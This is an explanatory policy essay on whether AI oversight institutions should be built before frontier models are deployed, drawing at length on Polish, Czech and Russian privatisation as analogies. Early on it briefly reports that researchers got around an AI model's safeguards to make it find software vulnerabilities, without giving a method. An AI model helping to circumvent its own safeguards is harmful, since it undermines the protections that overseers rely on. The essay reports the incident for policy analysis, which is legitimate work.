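# Should oversight institutions be built before AI capabilities are deployed?

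## What does it mean to build oversight before deployment?

Governments supervise many risky activities through specialised bodies, such as bank supervisors, drug agencies and nuclear inspectorates. Most such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are new or incomplete, but companies already sell powerful AI systems to the public. A government can finish building oversight before it allows such systems to be used, build it as their use spreads, or wait until harm shows where it is needed. The choice is most urgent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

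Suppose a company has finished such a model and wants to sell access to it, but no public body has both the skill and the right to examine it. The government can tell the company to wait until such a body exists, or let the sale go ahead and build oversight during or after it.

Something close to this happened in the United States in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those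 living in the United States or working for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), written for a national security audience, argues that the government lacked a trusted, standard process for checking its claim and choosing a proportionate remedy, and that this was the failure regardless of the claim's technical merits. Government researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did examine Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. But there was no settled procedure for using such findings to reach a decision.

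### What counts as an oversight institution

An oversight institution is a body with a mandate, access to information, competence, the power to sanction, and independence. Governments often have some of these without the others, and what is missing matters more than what the body is called.

A mandate is a legal task that specifies which companies, systems and harms it covers. In June the Commerce Department had plenty of power but no mandate for AI, so it used export law. Lawyers writing for Just Security noted that officials had long sent such licensing letters to single exporters, but never one this broad. Rasser adds that nobody has settled whether export law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on American servers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that officials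 had stretched an old law instead of creating a new authority.

Access to information means a right to see models, test results and records whether or not the company agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right, though it has the skill to test leading models and has usually done so before their release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute was not going to get them. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*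 (2026), also drawing on Politico, adds that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the US government had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both times, a foreign government and two private companies decided what the institute could see, for reasons unrelated to its staff or methods.

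A competent oversight institution has staff who can test a system and understand the results, and the money and computing power to do so. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal employees with AI expertise, and adds that the knowledge a regulator needs is scattered through the industry and slow to collect. Companies will gladly supply it, but their advice will also reflect their own interests.

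The power to sanction is the power to stop conduct or punish it. Independence is freedom from the companies under supervision and from day-to-day political orders. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates independence in law from independence in practice, which shows only in a regulator's decisions and behaviour. Funding also affects independence. Many regulators depend on the state budget, and some are moving towards fees from the firms they regulate. The OECD's *Best Practice Principles* for regulators largely overlap with the five parts, and their headings include clear roles, protection from undue influence and funding. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Principles for the Governance of Regulators* give the general reason for wanting the parts together, which is that whoever has the best information should also have the training and authority to decide, and should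 answer for the decision.

By this standard, a statute is not yet an institution. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statute can create a duty and leave the working details to later rules. Voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

A voluntary scheme has a different weakness, because the government can examine a model only if its developer agrees. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly withholds authority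 for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and noted that the order provided no new funding.

An agency without enough staff is harder to spot, because its paperwork looks complete. Peri-Khan Aqrawi-Whitcomb, who studies governments under fiscal and military strain, calls this an "institutional mirage". In *Managing the AI Future*, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) worries about cases where principles and procedures exist but depend on steady electricity, good records and trained officials, which tend to fail first in a crisis.

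The overseer does not have to be a government department. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that several competing private bodies would cope better than one public regulator, partly because overseers will need to adopt frontier AI themselves, quickly and inventively. A private body could have all five parts if a law gave it the mandate and the sanctions. Someone would need to monitor its independence, because a company that can choose its overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one.

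The five parts also come in degrees, so a government that means to wait for a working institution must decide how much of each is enough. Before anything is in use, it can insist on legal independence, a protected budget, trained staff and a rehearsed procedure. But it cannot fully check independence in practice in advance. If that independence shows only in decisions, a body that has had nothing to decide has no record of it.

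### Where a wait could apply

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether inside the company that made it or by release to others. People often use the word only for public launches, but its legal meaning can be broader. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

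A government could impose a wait at five points in a model's life. The last concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its maker.

| Point | Who can use the system | What a later decision can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet | Nearly everything: the developer can stop the run or delete the model |
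| Use inside the company | The developer's staff and its other AI systems | Access, but not the work the system has already done |
| Limited release | Chosen outside partners | Access, partner by partner |
| General release of a hosted model | Anyone with an account | Access, with disruption for every customer |
| Release of weights | Anyone with a copy | Very little |

Delaying training until oversight exists is stricter than delaying only deployment, because training comes first. Some people may want the stricter rule anyway, because internal use, the next step after training, is hard to see from outside. When a company starts using a new model internally, there is no launch and no customer to complain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the result as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. For example,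 a bill in the US Congress would let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where the drug agency receives trial protocols before testing starts.

Internal use is a form of deployment at least as serious as public release. Companies often give their own staff versions with fewer safeguards, including models built to comply with any request, and may let these models change company code or launch training runs. Management can cut off access in an afternoon, but the code changes remain, as does whatever the system contributed to its successor. This is why Kwon and Casper treat internal deployment as coming before release rather than alongside it.

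The June episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model, which stays on its own computers, after release. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide on the day of the order. Limited release gives finer control. The government let a set of American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. But a general release becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, and Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Aqrawi-Whitcomb, whose examples are systems that run payrolls or dispatch electricity, argues that a public body has leverage before it signs the contract and loses it once the system is embedded. Officials could still switch off the system at that stage, but few would dare to.

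The timing of oversight clearly matters when a developer releases a model's weights. Once outsiders have downloaded them, an order to the developer affects only the developer's own copy, and a delay that begins after the release does almost nothing to limit access.

### Three orders

*Oversight first* means delaying deployment until a working oversight institution exists. *Deployment first* means allowing use at once and building oversight later, usually after harm has shown where it is needed. *Concurrent building* means allowing use while the government builds the institution.

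In 2026, people disagree more often about whether to build oversight before or during deployment than about whether to deploy first and leave oversight for later. They still often argue as if the choice were between caution and neglect. Anthropic ended its account of the shutdown by calling for strong regulation and a durable, transparent process for government involvement in releases, and put Fable 5 back on the market the next day. The White House rejects licensing but ordered a testing framework. Aqrawi-Whitcomb wants certain safeguards in every contract before a public body buys a system for an essential service, but says in the same essay that she does not aim to slow adoption. All three want some kind of check, but none asks for a general halt until a regulator is ready.

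In practice, the federal government built oversight concurrently with deployment that summer. The June order gave agencies until 1 August to work out their tests and their voluntary framework, and Fable 5 came out one week after the signing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, and already described it as a de facto licensing system.

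Oversight first and concurrent building differ in whether a capability may be used before its oversight institution works. Supporters of waiting expect serious or irreversible harm in that interval, or doubt that anyone will finish the institution once companies and customers are used to the technology. Their opponents expect the harm to be small or repairable, put a high value on the benefits that waiting would postpone, and think that overseers learn by watching real systems. Until the institution starts to work, an outsider cannot easily tell concurrent building from deployment first, because both allow use before oversight and differ only in a promise to build the institution at the same time. The measure that distinguishes them is catch-up time, the years between wide use of a new technology and the arrival of an oversight institution able to restrain it.

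### Order and strictness

Building oversight before deployment does not necessarily make it strict. An institution that exists before deployment may approve nearly everything within days, while one that arrives ten years late may ban whole classes of product. The United States produced an example of each within two weeks in June 2026: first a framework for examining models before release, with no penalty for not participating, and then a cut-off of a model already on sale, which reached every user in the world.

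A pre-deployment gate is a test, filing or approval required before anyone may use or release a system. Such a requirement can exist without a regulator competent to enforce it. For example, a company can file a report that nobody has the training to read. A well-staffed regulator may also have no gate and rely on inspections and fines instead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treats the capacity to regulate as worth building in its own right. It argues that greater capacity brings a risk of abuse, but that any regime that has to follow a fast-changing technology probably needs it, whatever rules lawmakers later choose.

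The timing of oversight is not fully separate from its strictness. Requiring oversight first bans deployment until the oversight exists, and how long that takes depends on how fast the government can hire, fund and legislate. If the government is slow, the policy is strict, even if the eventual rules are gentle. Building early also has a drawback unrelated to strictness. In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix argued that new institutions are hard to change once they exist and that their first design will constrain or speed up whatever comes after. She took this as a reason to think hard about design early, but she also stressed how badly experts disagree about where AI is heading. A government that builds an institution before it knows what it will have to supervise may be stuck with the wrong one.

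Historical comparisons often fail to separate the timing of oversight from its strictness. Suppose one country set up its regulator early and gave it strict rules, while its neighbour did neither, and the first country fared better. The timing or the strict rules may explain the result, or the first country may already have been better run, which would also explain why it managed both.

### Why economic reform bears on the question

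Economists have argued for decades about a similar question, the order of economic reforms. Post-socialist governments handed state firms to private owners, and governments in many countries removed limits on what banks could lend, charge and borrow abroad. Governments set up the bodies meant to restrain this private activity before, during or after these reforms. In South Africa it became standard practice to set up a regulator before restructuring a public monopoly, according to Polity's *Promoting appropriate regulatory and competitive frameworks*, though ministers there worried that regulators were multiplying and making policy on their own. Researchers can study decades of results from these reforms, which they cannot yet do for AI. But governments start with less control over AI. A government that owns a steelworks, or has capped what banks may charge, can delay reform by doing nothing.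 An AI company already owns its model and in most places needs nobody's permission to use it, so a government that wants oversight first must create the power to delay deployment.

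## What happened when post-socialist states privatised before they had supervisors?

After communist rule collapsed in Central and Eastern Europe in 1989, the new governments owned most of their countries' industry and wanted to sell it or give it away. Several chose mass privatisation, the rapid transfer of many state firms to private owners, often through vouchers given to citizens. This left many people with small stakes in companies they could neither inspect nor control. When trading began, not every country had a body able to stop managers and large investors from taking the companies' money for themselves.

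Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer (2001), in *Coase versus the Coasians*, compared Poland with the Czech Republic. Both countries began market reforms in 1990 and had nearly finished the basic ones by 1994, and the World Bank gave them almost identical scores for the pace of change. Both also scored 5 out of 10 in the mid-1990s on an index of equality before the law and access to fair courts. The Czechs had most of the initial advantages. Their income per head in 1989 was $5,727, against $3,045 in Poland, and Prague is less than half as far from Frankfurt as Warsaw is. This makes it harder to argue that Poland's stock market did better only because the country started from a stronger position.

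### Two supervisors

Poland adopted its securities law in March 1991 and gave supervision to an independent commission that had no other task. A company needed a prospectus and the commission's permission before the public could trade its shares. The Warsaw exchange had nine listed companies at the end of that year, so the commission started with a small market to supervise.

The Czech Securities Act took effect on 1 January 1993, after the first round of voucher privatisation had begun, and required neither permission nor a prospectus. An office in the finance ministry supervised the market, which had 969 listed issues by the end of the year. The government did not create an independent commission until April 1998. Czech supervision therefore took more than four years to catch up, even if the commission worked well from its first day.

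Both supervisors could write regulations, grant and withdraw licences, and impose fines. But the Czech office lacked independence. It belonged to a ministry with many other concerns and, according to Glaeser and colleagues, no interest in regulating the stock market. It also had much less information. The Polish commission could inspect the books of brokerage firms, and Polish listed companies had to publish results every month. The Czech office had no right to inspect brokerage firms' books, and Czech companies reported once a year.

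The Polish commission showed its independence in 1994, when the state privatised Bank Śląski. The bank's brokerage, the largest in the country, favoured insiders when it allotted the bank's shares, and the commission took away its licence despite opposition from the finance ministry. In another case, Elektrim, a large conglomerate, issued a prospectus that omitted an agreement to sell shares in a valuable subsidiary below the market price. The commission referred the case to a prosecutor, outside shareholders tried to change the board, and the top manager had to step down.

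Glaeser and colleagues explain why one supervisor acted and the other did not with a simple model of an official who decides cases. The official can let every suspect go, punish everyone, or pay a personal cost *c* to find out who is guilty. Deciding a case correctly is worth *b* to the official, each punishment brings a career reward of *a*, and a fraction *p* of suspects are guilty. The average payoffs per case are:

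- letting everyone go: (1 − *p*)*b*
- punishing everyone: *a* + *pb*
- investigating: *b* + *pa* − *c*

Suppose *b* is 20, *c* is 7 and 30% of suspects are guilty. An official who gains nothing from punishing people gets 14 from letting everyone go and 13 from investigating, so does not investigate. With a reward of 6 per punishment, investigating yields 14.8 and becomes the best choice. With a reward of 16, the best choice is to punish everyone without investigating. If information becomes easier to get and *c* falls to 4, the official investigates even without a reward.

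Poland took both steps that improve enforcement in the model. It gave a specialised regulator a reason to find violations, and its disclosure rules made them easier to find. The model also implies that building a regulator too hastily is risky. If the facts are hard to establish, a strongly motivated regulator may punish the innocent along with the guilty, and a lenient one may do less harm.

### How tunnelling worked

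Tunnelling is the diversion of a firm's assets or profits by those who control it, at the expense of other shareholders. The word came into use for what happened in the Czech Republic in the mid-1990s, where investment funds had acquired large stakes in the newly private companies. A typical scheme had four steps:

1. A fund held a large stake in a company on behalf of the fund's own investors.
2. The fund's managers and the company's managers set up a new firm, sometimes offshore, which they controlled together.
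3. The fund sold its shares in the company to the new firm for less than the market price, at the expense of the fund's investors.
4. The company sold assets or products to the new firm, again too cheaply, at the expense of the company's other shareholders.

For example, if the fund sold a share trading at 100 crowns to its managers' new firm for 60, the firm gained 40 crowns at the expense of the fund's investors. Polish law had rules against several parts of such a scheme, but Czech law did not.

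| What made the scheme easier | Czech law | Polish law |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a large block of shares below the market price | Trades could take place off the exchange | Trades had to take place on an exchange |
| Keeping the buyer secret | No duty to disclose a large holding | Disclosure on crossing 10, 20, 33, 50, 66 and 75% |
| Taking control without paying the other shareholders | No duty to make them an offer | An owner who passed 50% had to offer to buy the rest |
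| Help from the bank that held the fund's assets | No duty to refuse improper instructions | Duty to refuse instructions that broke the law or the fund's rules |
| Keeping minority shareholders off the board | 51% of votes could appoint every director | Shareholders with 20% could elect a director |

Czech fund managers also owed no clearly regulated duty to their investors. Dealings between a company and its new owner could stay hidden until the annual report, and sometimes longer. Much of the diversion was therefore legal, and officials who wanted to stop it often had no rule to apply.

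The government began to close these gaps in 1996. It required large shareholders to disclose their holdings, tightened control of the funds, restricted trading off the exchange and partly separated commercial from investment banking, and only then set up the independent commission.

### Results on the two exchanges

A stock exchange helps companies raise money from strangers, who invest only if they expect a fair share of the profits. On the Warsaw exchange, 136 private companies made their first sale of shares to the public for cash between 1991 and 1998, while none did on the Prague exchange.

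| | Warsaw | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| First sales of shares for cash by private companies, 1991–1998 | 136 | 0 |
| Issues on the main market, 1995 | 65 | 62 |
| Issues on the main market, 1998 | 198 | 10 |
| Market value, 1998 | $20.5 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Market value as a share of GDP, 1998 | 14.1% | 24.2% |

The last row favours Prague because the Czech market was still much larger than the Polish one in 1998, relative to the economy, although it had shrunk from 32% of GDP in 1996. Voucher privatisation had put more than 1,500 companies on the exchange at once, so Prague began with a far larger stock of shares, and market value partly reflects that starting stock. New share sales for cash are a better test of supervision because they show whether investors would trust the market with fresh money.

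Most of the companies that left Prague's main market as it shrank from 62 issues to 10 stayed on the exchange, moving to a secondary market with less trading and weaker disclosure. The larger collapse was on the so-called free market, where shares hardly traded at all. Prague's total listings fell from 1,628 to 320 during 1997, the year before the commission was created.

Glaeser and colleagues found no good substitute for the inactive Czech stock exchange as a way for companies to raise money, though they had no data showing that the lack of share sales reduced investment. Czech banks lent mostly to the largest firms and had large bad loans, partly because of tunnelling at the banks themselves. Only one Czech company, a foreign-controlled telecommunications business, raised a notable sum abroad, $134 million in London in 1998. Industrial production rose by 73% in Poland between 1991 and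 1998 and fell by 3% in the Czech Republic, but a gap that wide must have had many causes besides the stock market.

### Why the market did not police itself

The Czech government had a considered reason for light supervision. Followers of the economist Ronald Coase argue that investors and companies can protect themselves through contracts, so the state only needs to provide courts to enforce them. Václav Klaus, the finance minister and later prime minister, held a similar view. He said in 1995 that the government knew it had to liberalise and privatise very early, even if the resulting markets were weak at first.

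Private protection for investors then had several years to develop, but it failed for practical reasons. The investment funds formed associations, but some powerful members were themselves tunnelling assets out of companies. A company could have promised in its charter to treat investors well, or even adopted Polish rules, but an inexperienced Czech court would have had to interpret and enforce that promise. Some companies listed their shares in Vienna or Berlin, but Czech law still governed them and none raised capital there.

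Czech reformers also expected competition to drive out companies that treated investors unfairly. Glaeser and colleagues reply that the most efficient companies may be the most attractive to steal from, in which case their efficiency could lead to their failure.

### What separated the two countries

Poland built its supervisor first, but this may not explain its success as well as the dates suggest. Glaeser and colleagues, citing research by the legal scholar John Coffee, report that Czech officials had settled most of their rules in 1991, before privatisation started and the investment funds existed. The government later put the rules into statute. The funds apparently did not lobby over the Securities Act, and the light rules reflected the government's own economic philosophy.

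So the Czech government had time to write stricter rules and chose not to. An independent commission created in 1991 could not have stopped much of the tunnelling under the rules the government actually adopted, because so much of it was legal. Poland and the Czech Republic differed most in securities law, especially disclosure and the control of brokers and funds, and in the supervisor's motivation to enforce it. Their general company law differed less, with Poland scoring 3 and the Czech Republic 2 on a six-point index of shareholder rights.

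Hungary gives some further evidence that strictness mattered more than the date. It reformed its securities law in 1990, before Poland or the Czech Republic, but its rules were less strict than Poland's and stricter than the Czech ones. By 1998 only five new private companies had listed in Budapest, three of them under foreign control. Hungarian companies raised about $80 million on the exchange in 1997 and 1998, against more than $2 billion in Poland. Hungary should have done best if an early start had been enough, but its results, like its rules, fell between those of the other two countries. However, Hungary also sold many firms directly to foreign owners, who had less need of a local stock market, so the comparison is not clean.

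The method of privatisation is another possible explanation. Vouchers brought hundreds of companies to the Prague exchange that might never have listed by choice, and many would probably have left under any supervisor. Vouchers also explain why no Czech company sold shares for cash as part of its privatisation, while 50 Polish ones did, but they do not so easily explain why no new private company went public in Prague. Glaeser and colleagues add that relatively few funds and related firms did much of the tunnelling, so a small supervisor could have watched them even with more than a thousand companies listed.

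Still, the pace of privatisation affected how hard the supervisor's job was. At the end of 1994, Warsaw had 44 listed companies and Prague had 1,024 listed issues, so the Polish commission could learn on a small market. Poland therefore came close to having oversight first on its stock exchange, but partly by accident, because political obstacles unrelated to supervision had slowed large-scale privatisation.

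The comparison supports having a strict, informed and independent supervisor when trading begins. It cannot show how Poland would have done if the same commission had been created in 1994. It also cannot show whether the Czech commission repaired the damage, because the figures end in the year that commission was created.

### Russia's mass privatisation

Russia privatised on a much larger scale and had weaker protection for shareholders. In March 1996 a business magazine asked brokers and fund managers to rate four post-socialist markets on questions such as disclosure and the treatment of small shareholders. According to Glaeser and colleagues, Poland ranked first, followed by Hungary and the Czech Republic, and Russia received the lowest score on every question. Most of Russia's transfer was over by then. *Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Gehlbach, 2012) puts the mass programme at some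 16,000 firms, and nearly all privatisation in manufacturing took place in 1993 and 1994.

Russia's privatisation programme gave managers and other employees large advantages in buying shares in their own firms. Critics thought this unwise, because many firms needed painful changes that insiders would resist. Defenders replied that nothing better was politically possible. Communists dominated parliament and no organised group was pressing for sales to outsiders, so the realistic alternative may have been continued state ownership. If the defenders were right, waiting for supervisors would have meant giving up the reform. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it is the best argument for Russia's decision to privatise before it had supervisors.

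Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) were among the early supporters of rapid privatisation who hoped that the profit motive would soon revive the economy. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, they concluded that rapid mass privatisation is likely to lead to massive self-dealing, where managers and controlling shareholders use the company to enrich themselves, unless a country already has good controls against it. They thought it implausible that a country just leaving central planning would have such controls. In their account, Russia made matters worse by selling its largest enterprises cheaply to crooks, who then used their wealth to block reforms that might have restrained them.

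Kraakman and colleagues regard institutions that control self-dealing as central to the successful privatisation of large firms. But they say punitive taxes, corrupt officials and organised crime could also cancel out the benefits of private ownership. They add that managers steal from state firms too, though perhaps more after privatisation. Theft that accompanies a reform also does political damage, because the public comes to associate the reform with the theft and turns against later reforms as well.

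Fox and Heller, in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, put more weight on how the state divided up and distributed its firms, stressing that it privatised them with untenable boundaries and gave too many shares to insiders. They argue that weak courts, poor disclosure and a lack of business trust cannot explain why Russian companies did so much worse than others, because these problems were common across the post-socialist world. The contrast between Poland and the Czech Republic weakens that argument, since disclosure and enforcement clearly did vary between post-socialist countries. Even so, a supervisor could not have made a hopeless factory profitable, and Russia had many weak firms to begin with.

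Share prices in Russia were extremely low. Even at their peak before the 1998 crash, the country's 200 largest companies were together worth about $130 billion, less than the chipmaker Intel. Investors valued each barrel of a Russian company's oil reserves at roughly one-twentieth as much as a Western company's. Fox and Heller attribute part of this discount to theft and mismanagement, and part to political instability and the risk that the state would seize assets.

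### What privatisation did to productivity

Share prices reflect what investors feared, but not whether factories worked better or worse under private owners. Brown and colleagues measured this with official records covering nearly all the manufacturing firms inherited from the Soviet system. Their data cover 26,521 initially state-owned firms from 1985 to 2004.

They estimated how much each firm produced from its workers and capital, and compared the change after privatisation with the change at state firms in the same industry and year. They also adjusted for each firm's usual productivity and, in the most demanding version, for its own growth trend. These adjustments matter because governments tend to privatise better firms. Without them, Russian firms under private domestic owners were about 17% more productive than state firms. When each firm was compared with its own usual productivity,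 the estimated effect of privatisation was negative.

Brown, Earle and the economist Álmos Telegdy had earlier applied the same methods in four countries. They estimated the effect of privatisation to domestic owners at −3 to −5% in Russia, 2–4% in Ukraine, 5–15% in Hungary and 14–24% in Romania. With the longer Russian records, Brown and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss of about 5–7%.

False accounts could distort these figures. Fox and Heller warned in 2000 that most Russian firms' accounts were fictional, because managers hid money from shareholders, tax collectors and the mafia. If private firms hid more of their sales than state firms did, they would look less productive than they were. Brown and colleagues calculated that private firms in Russia would have to hide an extra 25% of their revenue to explain the gap with Romania. In a business survey that asked indirectly about tax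 evasion, the extra amount was about 3% in Russia and larger in Hungary, where privatisation worked well.

Tunnelling could also lower measured productivity. If a manager sells a factory's output cheaply to a trading firm that he secretly owns, the factory appears to produce less even though its actual output hasn't changed. The Russian loss may therefore reflect some diversion of profits as well as worse management. But state managers did this too, and tunnelling could explain the difference between Russia and Ukraine only if it were far more common in private Russian firms than in private Ukrainian ones.

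Foreign owners did much better, raising productivity in Russia by about 15–43%, depending on the method, even though their firms operated under the same weak national rules. Some privatisations therefore succeeded despite poor supervision, which may matter less when a firm has an owner who can control its managers. The comparison across countries also does not measure supervision, so it cannot show how much of Russia's loss a better supervisor would have prevented.

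The average for domestic owners in Russia combines years with very different results. The effect was close to zero in 1994 and 1995, fell to about −15% in 1996 and stayed near that level through 1998. It had returned to zero by 2002, then rose to about 10% in 2003, 20% in 2004 and 30% in 2005, although the 2005 figure is based on less complete data. Hungarian and Romanian firms began to gain in the first year after privatisation, about a decade sooner than Russian firms.

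Institutions catching up may not be the only reason for this recovery. The effect of privatisation grew faster in western Russia, where firms were closer to customers and other businesses. For every 1,000 kilometres nearer a firm was to Moscow, the effect grew by about one more percentage point a year. It also grew more in regions where the economy and the public administration expanded. Brown and colleagues treat that last finding cautiously, because successful firms could have caused the expansion. They also leave open whether a ten-year delay was a serious failure or a minor drawback of a reform that worked in the end.

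### Why some Russian regions did better

Differences between Russian regions provide more direct evidence about what the state needs in place before a reform. The regions all privatised under one national programme at almost the same time, but they had inherited administrations of different sizes. Brown, Earle and Gehlbach (2009), in *Helping Hand or Grabbing Hand?*, found that privatisation raised productivity more where the bureaucracy was relatively large.

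In the later study, Brown and colleagues estimated the effect of privatisation separately for 77 regions. Some had gains like those in Central Europe, and many had losses. They compared these results with the number of regional officials per head at the start of the transition, before mass privatisation. They estimated that a region with 10% more officials per head had a privatisation effect about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points better. The relationship was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but it was not statistically significant in one and only marginally significant in two others. Larger and more urban populations also went with better results, while income, education and dependence on natural resources did not.

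*Bigger Bureaucracy Can Be Better* (Earle 2011) addresses the worry that prosperous regions simply hired more officials. After Earle and his co-authors controlled for population, urbanisation and similar factors, the remaining differences in staffing seemed to go back to Soviet development priorities. If so, they arose long before anyone planned to privatise, and comparing the regions comes close to an experiment. This comparison also separates early capacity from strict rules better than comparing Poland with the Czech Republic does, because much of the law was the same across Russia.

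Firms in regions with more officials reported spending less time and money on licences and paying smaller kickbacks for government contracts. Brown and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Larger administrations may have had more capacity, so helpful officials could deal with applications promptly. Or the officials may have been corrupt but competing with one another, so a firm asked for a large bribe could go to another official.

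The two readings lead to different advice. If capacity was the reason, a government should hire and train enough staff before it begins a reform. If competition was the reason, extra staff would help only where several officials can grant the same permission, and one large regulator with exclusive power could make bribery worse. The surveys don't show which reading is right, because shorter queues and smaller bribes are consistent with either.

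Unlike the supervisors Poland created, these officials handled licences, permits and infrastructure, and nobody had appointed them to stop tunnelling. Parts of the bureaucracy with little direct control over business were unrelated to the results of privatisation. The regional evidence therefore supports having a capable administration in place before a reform, but is of little help in judging whether a specialised watchdog must also come first.

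President Dmitry Medvedev announced a plan to cut the Russian bureaucracy by 20%, although public administration employed only 2.5% of Russian workers in 2009, compared with more than 4% in a typical post-communist country in the early 1990s. Earle warned that having fewer officials would lengthen queues and make firms more tempted to pay bribes to get to the front, unless the government also reduced the number of permits they needed.

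## Do the winners of an unsupervised start later support oversight?

Deployment first would be much safer if the people who profit from it later asked for oversight. Supporters of Russia's mass privatisation expected its winners to do this. About a year and a half after Anatoly Chubais took over the privatisation agency, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, called privatisation the country's most successful reform.

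Five years later, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the theory behind this hope. They argued that once the state has handed its firms to private owners, those owners have property to protect, so they press the government for the institutions that a market needs. Hoff and Stiglitz quote them in *After the Big Bang?* (2004) as saying that such "institutions would follow private property rather than the other way around". Many Western economists also favoured speed because a later government would find it hard to reverse a mass privatisation.

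The theory makes sense for an owner who means to keep a factory for twenty years. Observers of Russia used to ask why the managers of Gazprom, the giant gas company, would steal from it when they officially owned 35% of it and could make billions by running it well. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that the managers' choice depends on the future of property rights. A manager who doubts that the courts will protect his shares in five years can't count on those billions, and may do better by taking what he can now.

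### Build value or strip assets

Hoff and Stiglitz turned this reply into a model. Each owner controls a firm and can either build its value through an irreversible investment or strip its assets by moving cash to a safe place, tunnelling profits out and letting the machines wear out. Owners must choose before they know whether the country will get the rule of law, which here means that the state enforces contracts and property rights predictably and for everyone. That includes protecting minority shareholders from tunnelling, which is much of what a securities supervisor does.

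Whether owners invest in their firms or strip them then determines whether they support the rule of law. Owners who have invested want it because their future profits depend on it. Those who have stripped their firms have little left for the law to protect and may find it an obstacle. As more owners strip, the rule of law becomes less likely, which makes investing less attractive for everyone else.

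A numerical example shows how far this can go. Let *x* be the share of owners who oppose the rule of law, and suppose that the rule of law arrives with probability (1 − *x*)². Building value returns 1 if it arrives and 1/4 if it does not. The return to stripping equals the owner's stripping ability, which ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the rule of law does not affect it. The expected return to building is therefore:

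1/4 + 3/4(1 − *x*)²

Owners strip if their stripping ability is greater than this. Because ability ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the share of owners who strip is 1 minus the expected return to building. These are also the owners who oppose the rule of law, so:

*x* = 3/4 − 3/4(1 − *x*)²

The equation has two solutions, 0 and 2/3. At 0, every owner builds and the rule of law is certain to arrive, but this outcome is unstable. If owners come to expect that 10% of them will oppose the rule of law, its chance of arriving falls to 81% and the expected return to building falls to about 0.86, so about 14% of owners strip. Once owners expect 14% to be opposed, about 20% strip, and the share keeps rising until it reaches two-thirds. At that point the rule of law has a 1/9 chance of arriving and the expected return to building is 1/3. Two-thirds of owners can do better than that by stripping, so no owner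 gains by switching.

No owner in the example can get more than 1 from stripping. If all owners built value under the rule of law, none would lose and nearly all would gain. The average return would be 1, compared with about 0.56 when two-thirds of them strip. Each owner chooses sensibly given what the others do, but together they block a legal system that would make them richer.

### What the result depends on

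The numbers in the example are illustrative, not estimates for Russia, and the outcome is sensitive to them. If the chance of the rule of law were 1 − *x* instead of (1 − *x*)², the only solution would be *x* = 0 and the optimistic theory would be right. Squaring increases the effect of a small opposition. If 10% oppose the rule of law, its chance falls by 19 percentage points instead of 10.

The return to building without the rule of law matters just as much. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the stable share of opponents falls to one-third and the chance of the rule of law rises to 4/9. If it rises to 0.5, the bad outcome disappears. So in this example a state can hand out property before its legal system is complete, as long as it makes honest business pay reasonably well in the meantime. Owners will then support completing the system. This supports some early protection, but not necessarily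 making everyone wait until the institutions are finished.

Hoff and Stiglitz also assume that owners are numerous and small, and that none can buy private protection from the state or get laws written for his own benefit. This assumption favours reform, which would face a further obstacle in a country where a few very powerful owners could do these things.

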